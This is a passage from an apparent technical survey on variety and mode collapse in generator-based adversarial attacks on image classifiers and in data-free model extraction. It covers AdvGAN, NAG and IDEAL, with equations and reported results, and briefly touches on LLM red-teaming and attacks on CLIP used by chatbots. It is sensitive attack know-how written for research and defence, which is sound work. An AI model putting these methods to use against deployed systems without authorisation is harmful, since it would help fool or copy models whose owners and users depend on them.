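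GAN images don't fully pass as real either. When Song and colleagues paired each of their generated digits with a real one, people picked out the generated digit 77% of the time for one defence and 78% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. For perturbation attacks strong enough to succeed about as often, the figures were 93% and 88%. An image that looks generated can still be a useful test of a classifier if people agree on what it shows. All of these studies evaluate images one or two at a time, so a generator that kept repeating one convincing image would score well.

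### Errors that occur naturally

A tester may care more about finding the errors that a classifier will make in use than about fooling people. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) use the term "natural adversarial sample" for an ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong. These errors often occur because the classifier relies on the background. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. Other classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, probably because they have learned the same shortcuts.

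Collins and colleagues argue that AdvDiff mostly finds a different kind of error. They compared its images with those that the diffusion model made without the attack and found that they differed only by a small perturbation. This would help to explain the high success rates, because almost any image has errors of that kind close to it. It would also mean that a diffusion model's greater diversity contributes little to those rates, since the attack can perturb whatever image the model generates.

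Collins and colleagues' own method, NatADiff, steers the diffusion model towards images that contain features of both the true class and the wrong one. It also shows the classifier several transformed copies of the image, such as rotated or cropped versions, and averages the results. Averaging tends to cancel out perturbations that work only on exact pixels, but it preserves visible features of the wrong class. Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff succeeds about as often as other leading attacks against the classifier it targets and transfers much better to other classifiers.

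NatADiff's images also had a lower FID to known natural errors than images made with classifier guidance alone, the approach AdvDiff uses. This is better evidence about natural errors than a success rate, because it compares the attack's output with mistakes that classifiers make on real photographs. But FID can fail to detect missing modes, so a low value doesn't show that NatADiff finds every kind of natural error.

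Low variety within each class seriously limits which misclassified images a search can find. If a generator only produces images of sharks in the sea, searching its latent codes can't reveal that the classifier fails on sharks on sand, even if the search finds some other error from every starting code.

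## Training a generator to produce perturbations

A tester can train a generator to produce perturbations for existing photographs, such as one of a shark on sand, instead of generating whole images. The real images then provide the variety that GANs tend to lose, so missing modes matter much less than in a search of latent codes. However, the perturbations can become repetitive, and the usual training objectives do little to prevent this.

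### AdvGAN's three loss terms

In AdvGAN, the generator takes a real image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size. The discriminator D and the target classifier f both receive the sum, x + G(x). Xiao and colleagues train the generator to lower

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),\,t\big)}_{\text{fooling}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)\big]}_{\text{realism}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big)}_{\text{size}}$$

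The fooling term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in t, the wrong label the attacker chose. The realism term is the ordinary GAN objective, applied to the perturbed images. The size term is zero until the length of the perturbation exceeds c. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

None of these terms rewards variety directly. Each is an average of scores for single images, so a generator could add the same pattern to all of them and still score well, as long as the pattern is small, hard to detect and effective on every image. The realism term may discourage this indirectly, because a discriminator can learn to recognise a pattern that appears in every generated image. But the generator can then switch to another single pattern, much as an ordinary GAN can cycle between modes.

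Xiao and colleagues describe their examples as diverse but measure only success, speed and realism. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of images with all three loss terms and on 91.1% without the realism term. Once trained, the generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second, while a method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each image took more than three hours. When people compared AdvGAN's perturbed photographs with the originals, they judged the perturbed one more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

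Because the perturbed images are so close to real ones, recall and coverage would be of little use for measuring variety in this kind of attack. A set of perturbed photographs can cover the data almost perfectly even if every photograph has the same perturbation. Measuring the variety requires comparing the perturbations or the errors they cause.

Researchers still build on AdvGAN. When an attacker applies the generator repeatedly to one image, the perturbation grows rapidly. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) addresses this problem. Among other changes, it gives the generator information about the original image at each step.

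### Why the fooling term narrows the output

AdvGAN's generator has no latent code, so it always produces the same perturbation for the same image. A latent code would allow several, but the fooling term gives the generator no reason to use it. Suppose a generator produces perturbation δ for a given image with probability p(δ), and let ℓ(δ) be the classifier's loss on the perturbed image, which is higher the more wrong the classifier is. An attacker who wants the highest average loss faces a simple limit:

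$$\max_{p}\;\sum_{\delta} p(\delta)\,\ell(\delta) \;=\; \max_{\delta}\,\ell(\delta)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, and a generator that always produces the best perturbation reaches that value. The average is also linear in p, so moving probability from a weaker perturbation to a stronger one raises the average at a constant rate. The weaker perturbation therefore ends up with no probability.

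If three perturbations have losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, using them equally gives an average loss of 0.63, and using only the first gives 0.9. The second perturbation is almost as good as the first, but any use of it lowers the average below 0.9. The same reasoning applies to AdvGAN's size term and, while the discriminator stays fixed, to its realism term, as in an ordinary GAN.

Training may not reach the best distribution that the argument identifies. It changes the generator's parameters in small steps, so different codes could settle on different perturbations, each better than anything nearby. But nothing in the objective pushes the perturbations apart. Attacks on language models show a similar narrowing. In three training runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the average distance between the attacks a model wrote for the same task fell from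 about 0.23 to 0.14, while the attacks kept succeeding.

One remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one perturbation and largest when it is spread evenly. The attacker then maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \lambda\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\lambda)}$$

The weight λ sets how much average loss the attacker will give up for variety. For the three perturbations above, the best distributions are as follows.

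| Entropy weight λ | Share with loss 0.9 | Share with loss 0.8 | Share with loss 0.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

With a weight of 0.2, the generator uses both strong perturbations and almost never uses the weak one, which hardly works. When the weight is raised to 1, the weak one makes up a fifth of the generator's output.

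### Adversarial distributional training

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, put this entropy term into the training of classifiers. For each training image x with label y, they look for a distribution of perturbations, all within a fixed bound, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\delta)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\big] + \lambda\,H(p)$$

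where 𝓛 is the classifier's loss and H is the entropy. The classifier then trains on samples from this distribution. Dong and colleagues point out that without the entropy term the best distribution would shrink to a single point, and the method would become ordinary training on one adversarial example per image. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, use a related approach, with a distribution that favours high-loss points close to each training image.

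Dong and colleagues tried three ways to represent the distribution. One fits a separate bell curve to each image and squeezes its samples into the allowed range. Another trains a network to predict the bell curve from the image. The last is closest to AdvGAN with a latent code: a generator g takes both the image and a random code z and outputs a perturbation. Nobody can calculate the entropy of such a generator's output exactly, so the researchers maximise a lower bound on it:

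$$H(p) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q\big(z\,|\,g(z,x)\big)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Here q is a second network that predicts the code from the perturbation. This works much like the pairing loss Lin and colleagues used to keep generated images apart, and faint differences may satisfy it too.

Dong and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between perturbed copies of the same image. It was 1.95 for copies from the fitted bell curves and 1.56 for copies from PGD started at different random points, so PGD's results were similar but far from identical. If the bound was 8/255 per pixel value, as in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, two patterns that used the full bound with random signs would be about 2.5 apart.

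The extra variety did little to weaken the attacks. A classifier hardened with PGD had an accuracy of 49.97% under attack from the fitted bell curves and 50.03% under PGD. The two versions that use a network were about as strong against that classifier, but they reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy only to 9% to 10%, while PGD reduced it to 0%. Dong and colleagues suspect that a single network lacks the capacity to learn suitable perturbations for every image.

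Raising the entropy weight broadened the learned distributions, and it generally helped the classifier until the weight became too large. But entropy and distance both measure how much the pixels differ, and two perturbations with very different pixels can still exploit the same weakness in the classifier.

### One pattern for all images or one for all codes

A perturbation generator can produce the same pattern for every image, or the same pattern for every latent code given a single image. The linearity argument explains only the repetition across codes. The best perturbation may differ between images, and a flexible enough generator would learn the best one for each. If it uses one pattern for all images, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity or a weakness that affects the classifier on nearly every image.

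In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) found this repetition even in generators that take an image as input and so could have varied their output. One of them, LTP, is trained to change a classifier's internal features as much as possible. It produced nearly the same pattern of circles for every image. Of the 512 feature channels it was supposed to disrupt, about 424 hardly changed, and the eight that changed most all responded to circular textures. The training objective measured only the total change, so a large effect on a few channels was enough to satisfy it.

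LTP was still a strong attack. When trained against one classifier, VGG16, it had an average fooling rate of 71.5% against 16 other convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation.

### Universal perturbations

An attack can even use a single pattern on purpose. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation v that works on most images. If ξ is the largest size allowed and 1 − δ is the desired fooling rate, v must satisfy

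$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_x\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

They calculated such patterns for six ImageNet classifiers from 10,000 training images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. On 50,000 new images, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. A pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one classifier on more than 30% of new images. The patterns also transferred to other classifiers, and the one for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five on at least 53% of images.

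A high fooling rate therefore doesn't require varied perturbations, and the errors can be repetitive too. For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the wrong label that most images received, and found that a few dominant labels accounted for most of these labels. They suggest that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. A tester who used such a perturbation would learn about only a few kinds of error.

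Researchers disagree about how much universal perturbations vary from one calculation to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five by shuffling the training images and called them diverse because their normalised inner products, which are 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.1. Yet they also noted that the five looked similar. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) likewise found that perturbations aimed at the same class looked alike, and that adding a penalty for similarity mostly rearranged the same shapes. Such rearrangement may explain the disagreement, because an inner product compares two patterns pixel by pixel and can be near 0 even for a texture and a shifted copy of it.

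Changing the target increased variety more than the penalty did. Targeting particular species of bird instead of birds in general produced a distinct pattern for each species.

Universal perturbations also work on newer models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text and process images for many chatbots. They made a single perturbation that works across images, datasets, models and tasks, including classifying images and answering questions about them. The perturbation transferred better when they increased the pool of models they chose from while building it, from 16 up to 64. Variety among the models can therefore help an attack transfer even when there is only one perturbation.

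### Network for Adversary Generation

Because universal perturbations resembled one another, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to produce many different ones. Their Network for Adversary Generation (NAG) takes a latent code of ten numbers, but no image, and outputs a pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The target classifier replaces the discriminator and stays fixed during training.

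The loss has two parts. Let q′ be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label after the attacker adds the perturbation. For a batch of B images xₙ and perturbations δₙ, training lowers

$$-\log(1-q') \;-\; \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\,f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

The first part rewards perturbations that make the classifier less confident in its original label. The second part, the diversity loss, adds two different perturbations, δₙ and δₙ′, to the same image and rewards the generator for a large cosine distance d between the classifier's probabilities for the two results. Mopuri and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight in their main experiments.

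The diversity loss compares pairs of perturbations, so the average is no longer linear in the distribution of perturbations. A generator that produces only one pattern gets no diversity reward. In the example with losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, suppose every two different perturbations are a distance of 1 apart and the diversity reward has a weight of 0.2. The best shares are then 0.625, 0.375 and 0. These are close to the shares that the entropy bonus gives, except that the generator never produces the weakest perturbation.

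The variety of NAG's perturbations did not lower its fooling rate. The table compares this rate with that of the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the classifiers that both attacked. NAG's figures are averages over 100 generated perturbations.

| Target classifier | Universal perturbation, fooling rate (%) | NAG, fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 94.1 |
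| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 96.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 90.4 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 87.2 |

The fooling rates of NAG's patterns typically differed from the average by only two or three percentage points, so almost any code gave an effective pattern. NAG also uses a different fooling loss from the older method, so its gains may not come from diversity.

Mopuri and colleagues judged the variety of the patterns mostly by eye. They also moved in small steps from one code to another and found that the pattern changed smoothly while the fooling rate stayed high. This suggests that the generator had learned a continuous range of patterns, not just a few.

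*NAG: Network for Adversary Generation* measured the variety of the errors by adding the perturbations to 50,000 images and counting how many of the most common predicted labels it took to account for 95% of the predictions. For VGG-F, the count was 257 with NAG and 173 with the older method. Predictions spread evenly over ImageNet's thousand classes would give a count of 950, so NAG's errors were still concentrated on a minority of labels. NAG's count also comes from an average over ten patterns, so it combines the variety of labels that each pattern causes with the differences between patterns.

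The diversity loss does have a price at higher weights. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50 that differed only in that weight.

| Weight of the diversity loss | Fooling rate (%) | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0 | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3 | 348 |

Raising the weight of the diversity loss from 0.1 to 1 adds 62 labels and lowers the fooling rate by 2.4 points. Raising it from 1 to 10 adds only 33 more labels and lowers the fooling rate by another 10.4 points. These results are better evidence about the diversity loss than the comparison with universal perturbations, because only the weight changed, but they cover a single classifier.

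### Whether varied perturbations transfer better

A generator can also take both an image and a latent code. In *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) warn that such a generator may learn to ignore the code. Their attack, ADA, therefore rewards it for responding to a change of code:

$$\frac{\big\|A(x+\delta_{z_1})-A(x+\delta_{z_2})\big\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}$$

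This has the same form as the mode-seeking loss for images, but A is a map of the features that matter most for the classifier's decision. Two perturbations count as different only if they change those features differently, so variation in irrelevant pixels does not affect the loss.

Kim and colleagues argue that an attack without variety overfits to the classifier it was made for. Against Inception v3, the classifier used in training, ADA succeeded on 96.1% of images and the closest competing attack on 98.5%. Against a combination of four other classifiers, ADA succeeded on 85.3% and the competing attack on 77.6%. These results fit their argument, but the competing attack optimises each image separately and uses no generator, so the two attacks differ in much more than variety.

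*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a later comparison of generators, is less favourable. It tested seven generator-based attacks on eight undefended classifiers and five defences. ADA had an average success rate of 44.1%. LTP, the generator that Nakka and Alahi found repeating its circles, had the highest average, at 75.1%. The paper concludes that varied perturbations bring limited gains against transformers, a newer design of classifier than convolutional networks. ADA and LTP disrupt different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it shows that perturbations from a repetitive generator can transfer much better than those from one trained to be varied.

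Variety may help more when the attacker can try several perturbations on each image. Nakka and Alahi trained separate generators, each to disrupt a single feature channel, and kept the 40 that transferred best. They counted an image as fooled if at least one perturbation changed its label. The table shows average fooling rates, in percent, for LTP and for their method.

| Target classifiers | LTP, one try | NAT, one try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
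|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| 7 transformers | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |

The gain from extra tries is a useful measure of variety, because a second perturbation raises the rate only if it fools the classifier on images where the first one failed. By this measure, the generators differed but overlapped a lot. If ten perturbations each fooled a transformer on 25% of images, independently of one another, together they would fool it on 94%, rather than the observed 44.9%. Some of the shortfall may have arisen because the later generators were weaker than the first, or because some images are hard for any perturbation to affect. Nakka and Alahi also acknowledge that some of their generators target similar features.

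They gave only their own method more than one try, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from aiming each generator at a different channel. Ten LTP generators trained from different random starting values might also fool the classifier on more images than one does. Comparing the two methods with the same number of tries would show whether aiming at different channels helps.

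## Generating training data for a copy of the target classifier

Most of the attacks described so far need access to the target classifier's parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't have this access, but can find each adversarial example by trial and error, often with hundreds of queries per image, or train a substitute model and rely on its adversarial examples transferring to the target. *Back in Black*, a survey by Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues (2021), describes the original substitute attack, in which the attacker already has part of the target's training data and asks the target to label it.

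Many attackers have no such data, particularly when the target works on private material such as medical images. Data-free model extraction replaces the missing data with images from a generator. According to *DaST*, its method was the first to train a substitute for adversarial attacks without any real data. In a test on an online digit classifier that returned only labels, DaST used 20 million queries to train the substitute, and new adversarial examples then needed no further queries. A trial-and-error attack needed about 670 queries per image, so DaST uses fewer queries in total only if an attacker wants more than about 30,000 adversarial images.

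### The training loop

For each image that the generator G produces, the target classifier f returns either a label or a full set of probabilities. The substitute s trains to give the same answer. The generator then trains to produce images on which the two models disagree. If d measures the difference between two answers, the contest is

$$\max_G \, \min_s \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,d\big(f(G(z)),\,s(G(z))\big)\big]$$

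The attacker can't calculate how a change to the generator would affect the target's answers. Two early methods, MAZE and DFME, estimate this with many extra queries. A later one, DisGUIDE, uses several substitutes and trains the generator to produce images on which the substitutes disagree. If two substitutes give different answers, at least one must differ from the target. *FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, still uses MAZE and DisGUIDE as its examples of the data-free approach.

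This loop uses no real images, so low diversity in the generator's output does not mean it has failed to match a dataset. The images don't have to look like real objects. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained accurate substitutes on synthetic images that people could not recognise.

The best-reply argument for ordinary GANs still applies, however. Against a fixed substitute, the generator does best by mapping every code to the one image on which the substitute and the target disagree most. Once the substitute has learned the target's output for that image, the generator has to produce a different one. This can help by supplying inputs that the substitute has not yet learned, but the substitute may forget the earlier ones.

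### What repeated samples cost

A substitute learns how the target behaves only where the generated samples fall. If the target assigns these samples only three of its ten labels, the substitute will rarely predict the other seven, which limits its accuracy to about 30% on a test set with equally sized classes. Repetition within a class is also harmful, because a substitute trained on only one style of 7 has no examples of where the target separates 1s from other styles of 7.

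Repeated images also waste queries, since a classifier normally gives the same image the same answer. Yuan, Ding and colleagues estimated that copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with their method would take about 750 million queries and cost $187,500 at Amazon's prices. If nine out of ten of those images were repeats, $168,750 of that would be spent on answers the attacker already had.

Querying the target with near-identical images can be useful, because two that receive different labels show where its decision boundary lies. In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) alter generated images until the substitute's prediction is uncertain, then query the target for their labels.

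An attacker without real data may not notice that the generator has collapsed, because they can compare the substitute with the target only on generated images. If the generator keeps producing the same image of a 7, a substitute trained on that image will agree with the target about it. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They found that attackers whose data are simpler than the target's training data tend to overestimate how well the attack has worked.

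### DaST's results and later tests

*DaST* warns that an unconstrained generator is likely to cover only a small range of inputs and few classes. Its generator therefore has a separate set of layers for each class, and a "label-control loss" rewards the generator when the substitute recognises the requested class. The generator could satisfy this loss by producing only one image per class.

The table shows the accuracy of DaST's substitutes and the success rate of the adversarial examples made with them. The attack is BIM, which builds a perturbation in small steps. The last column gives the success rate for a substitute trained on real data.

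| Target | Answers returned | Substitute's accuracy (%) | Transfer (%) | Transfer with real data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Probabilities | 97.82 | 96.36 | 85.70 |
| MNIST | Labels | 83.95 | 64.61 | 85.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 25.15 | 59.71 | 59.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels | 20.35 | 28.42 | 59.18 |
| Online digit classifier | Probabilities | 79.35 | 96.42 | 66.25 |
| Online digit classifier | Labels | 90.75 | 98.35 | 66.25 |

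On CIFAR-10, a substitute that classified only a quarter of the test images correctly was as useful for transferring adversarial examples to the target as one trained on the target's own data. An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may therefore not need an accurate copy.

The substitute's architecture also strongly affected transfer. Against the same VGG-16 target on CIFAR-10, transfer was 93.13% with a substitute of similar design and 31.70% with a ResNet-18. Comparisons between generators therefore mean little unless the substitutes have the same architecture.

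Later researchers got very different results with DaST. For BIM attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that return only labels, the originally reported success rate was 28.42%. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports 44.72% with 500,000 queries, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.94% with 150,000.

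In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) measured the accuracy of substitute classifiers trained with DaST. The substitutes reached 16% to 24% on MNIST with 25,000 queries and about 15% on CIFAR-10 with 250,000. Guessing would give 10% on either dataset. Since DaST used 20 million queries on an online classifier, the low accuracy may be due more to the small number of queries than to any collapse of the generator.

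### Class-balance entropy

Zhang and colleagues wanted to copy a classifier with few queries, so they needed each batch of generated images to include every class. Let p̄ₖ be the average probability that the substitute gives to class k over a batch. The class-balance entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

With ten classes, the entropy H ranges from 0, when the substitute puts every image in the same class with certainty, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when the classes are balanced. Like the Vendi score, it can be converted into an effective number, here e^H classes. Losing one class lowers the entropy only from 2.30 to 2.20.

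The entropy can reach its maximum even if every class contains one repeated image, so maximizing it can help against missing classes but not against intra-mode collapse. It can also reach its maximum if the batch consists of copies of one ambiguous image to which the substitute assigns a 10% probability for each class. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a second loss that rewards confident predictions. When they removed that loss, the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.82% to 10.68%, about the level of guessing.

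The balance also depends on the substitute's predictions. These are often wrong early in training, so a batch that the substitute classifies evenly across the classes may receive very unequal numbers of each label from the target.

Other researchers give the same loss term broader names. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* calls it a "diversity loss", though it measures only the balance between classes.

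### Signs of collapse in earlier methods

Zhang and colleagues also compared images that different methods generated for MNIST. They noticed "very similar patterns" in the images from two earlier methods, DFME and ZSDB3, and concluded that these samples lacked diversity. They judged this by eye and did not count near-duplicates or calculate a diversity score.

With 25,000 queries to the same target, the substitute's accuracy was 96.32% for IDEAL, 62.86% for DFME and 35.98% for ZSDB3. Repetitive images may have contributed to the gap, but the methods also use their queries differently. IDEAL uses one query per image, while ZSDB3 uses about 1,000 to reconstruct the target's probabilities for a single image. At that rate, 25,000 queries would cover only about 25 digits, too few for a good training set even if they were perfectly varied.

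### A fresh generator for each batch

IDEAL restarts its generator from random parameters in every round. Zhang and colleagues tested the restarts and the entropy loss by removing each in turn. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in percent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Version | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.32 | 86.91 | 68.82 | 57.95 |
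| Without entropy loss | 95.76 | 83.21 | 62.68 | 54.31 |
| Without restarts | 95.26 | 80.53 | 55.32 | 51.25 |

Restarting the generator helped more than the entropy loss on every dataset. A generator that keeps its parameters may keep producing the same kinds of images, and a restarted one is less likely to do so. Restarts may also stop the generator from adapting too closely to the substitute's peculiarities. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how varied the images were with and without restarts, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

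Yuan, Chen and colleagues also use a temporary generator for each batch, and they keep all the generated images in a memory bank so that the substitute can be trained on them again. Removing the entropy loss made little difference, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.86% to 76.87% and accuracy under a strong perturbation attack from 39.51% to 38.87%. The effect may be smaller than in IDEAL because the memory bank evens out differences between batches. They also used about 150 times as many queries, 38.4 million, so the substitute was probably trained on plenty of examples even of neglected classes.

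### Mode-seeking losses and direct optimisation

Unlike the entropy loss, which compares classes, the mode-seeking loss compares individual images, so it could also reduce repetition within a class. Yuan, Ding and colleagues added this loss to a generator based on AC-GAN and compared the result with a method that uses no generator. That method starts each image from random noise and adjusts its pixels until the substitute's prediction matches a randomly chosen set of probabilities.

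| Target | Generator with mode-seeking loss (%) | Direct optimisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 91.02 | 92.03 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 93.95 | 93.97 |
| SVHN, ResNet34 | 93.34 | 93.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 33.44 | 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 12.69 | 80.79 |

Direct optimisation and the generator gave almost equally accurate substitute classifiers for digits, but the generator failed on CIFAR-10. Yuan, Ding and colleagues suspect that it still suffered from mode collapse. This is plausible because direct optimisation uses separate optimisations, with no shared network that could make them all collapse. However, the choice of targets may also explain the failure, since the generator aimed for a confident prediction of one class while direct optimisation used a wider range of target probabilities. They also didn't test the generator without the mode-seeking loss, so the effect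 of that loss is unknown.

Yuan, Ding and colleagues calculated Inception Scores and FIDs for their directly optimised images, but not for the generator's images. Most of the published values for CIFAR-10 are identical to those for SVHN, which suggests a copying error. The scores therefore give little help in deciding whether collapse caused the failure.

### Generated data that keep changing

A generator could produce many kinds of images over a whole attack while giving the substitute only one kind in each batch. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* studies a related problem, in which the substitute's accuracy rises and falls as the generated data change. In one DisGUIDE attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the substitute's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real test images can't tell which of these points is the better one to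 stop at.

The paper's method, MetaDFME, trains the generator to preserve patterns that remain useful from round to round, then adapts it briefly to the current substitutes. After 10 million queries, its substitute was 85.24% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.82% for DisGUIDE's, and 56.42% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.21%. During the last quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, the 95% confidence interval for MetaDFME's mean accuracy was ±0.35 points, about half as wide as DisGUIDE's.

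These gains came from making the data change less between rounds, so they are not evidence that greater variety helps. The paper tests both methods only with the entropy loss included. It attributes the swings to shifts in the generated data but does not measure those shifts directly.

### Pretrained diffusion models

Another way to avoid a collapsed GAN is to use a diffusion model that someone else has already trained on a huge collection of images. Shao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate images of each class. The results were too varied for training a copy of the target. They included drawings, close-ups and pictures of text, and for some classes the target classified fewer than 10% of the images as the intended class.

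Shao and colleagues therefore kept images for which the target's output hardly changed after they added a little noise, assuming that these resembled the target's training data. They then generated many variations of these images. The table shows the success rate of BIM attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier that returns probabilities.

| Training images for the substitute | Any wrong label (%) | A chosen wrong label (%) |
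|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion output | 60.85 | 21.47 |
| Selected images only | 65.51 | 25.24 |
| Variations of selected images | 97.59 | 50.46 |

Selecting suitable images helped a little, and varying them helped much more. Variety was therefore most useful among images similar to those the target was trained on. In the same study, DaST, which uses a GAN, had a success rate of 31.10% for causing any wrong label, lower than even the plain diffusion images.

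Part of a diffusion model's advantage comes from its training on real photographs. Shi and colleagues trained a substitute on images that Stable Diffusion generated from CIFAR-10's class names. The substitute's accuracy was 80.6% before any queries to the target and 87.86% after 200,000. Most of this accuracy came from the diffusion model and the class names, not from copying the target. A generator trained from scratch has neither the pretraining nor the class names.

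Shi and colleagues blame the poor results of GAN-based methods partly on collapse. With 5,000 queries, those methods reached only 10% to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74% to 82% for Shi and colleagues' method. But GAN-based methods normally use millions of queries, and DisGUIDE exceeded 80% with 10 million. The comparison is good evidence that pretrained diffusion models save queries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. Oliynyk and colleagues also found that attacks using diffusion-generated images could match earlier data-free attacks with about a hundredth of the queries, though their ResNet substitutes also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

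### Diversity, accuracy and transfer

The most direct evidence that variety improves transfer comes from another experiment by Shao and colleagues. They changed the number of images per class that their method selects and makes variations of. Going from two to five and then to ten raised the attack success rate for the same number of queries, but going to 20 or 50 added little. This fits the idea that a substitute needs only enough variety to learn the target's behaviour. The experiment used a diffusion model and one target, so the benefit may level off at a different point for GANs.

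The evidence for GANs is less direct. IDEAL's tests linked balanced classes and restarted generators to higher accuracy but did not measure transfer, and DaST's results on CIFAR-10 show that accuracy is a poor proxy for transfer. A better experiment would keep the target, the substitute's architecture and the number of queries fixed, and change only how often the generated images repeat within each class.

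Accuracy is also the wrong measure for someone who wants a copy that makes the target's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish it from fidelity, here meaning the share of test images to which the substitute and the target give the same label, right or wrong. If the target is right on 90% of images and the substitute is right on exactly the same ones, both have an accuracy of 90%, but fidelity could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on how often they make the same mistake on the rest. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, substitutes reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its errors. A tester who uses a substitute to look for the target's failure regions could therefore miss many of them, even if the substitute is almost as accurate as the target. Only one paper in their survey reported fidelity for an attack that used only artificial data.

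## Using generated attacks to train and test defences

Developers can run the same attacks on their own classifiers. In adversarial training, they add the generated examples to the training data with correct labels. They can also use generated examples to estimate how often a classifier fails. Both uses are less reliable when the generator's examples vary little. If a developer relies on one generator for both, the test can't detect weaknesses to the kinds of attack that were missing from the training data.

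### An example with ten failure regions

Suppose a classifier has ten failure regions, each containing 0.5% of the inputs it will receive in use, so it misclassifies 5% of those inputs. A developer's generator reaches only two of these regions. The developer searches the generator's latent codes, collects 10,000 misclassified images from the two regions, and retrains the classifier on them. If retraining fixes both regions and changes nothing else, the measured success rate of the same attack falls to zero, but the other eight regions remain and the error rate in use falls only from 5% to 4%.

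Collecting a million images instead of 10,000 would not help, because they would come from the same two regions. An attacker with a different generator would probably still succeed. If that generator also reaches two regions, chosen at random, 44 of the 45 possible pairs include at least one region the developer has not fixed.

The developer could instead estimate the error rate from random samples. Before retraining, the estimate would be about 1%, because the generator never produces images from the other eight regions. After retraining, the developer might find no errors in 3,000 samples, which would normally give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. Here that limit applies only to images the generator can make, and the error rate in use is 40 times higher than the limit.

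In practice, training a classifier on one kind of error may also fix related errors, but it can make the classifier worse at inputs it used to classify correctly.

### A Turing test for dialogue

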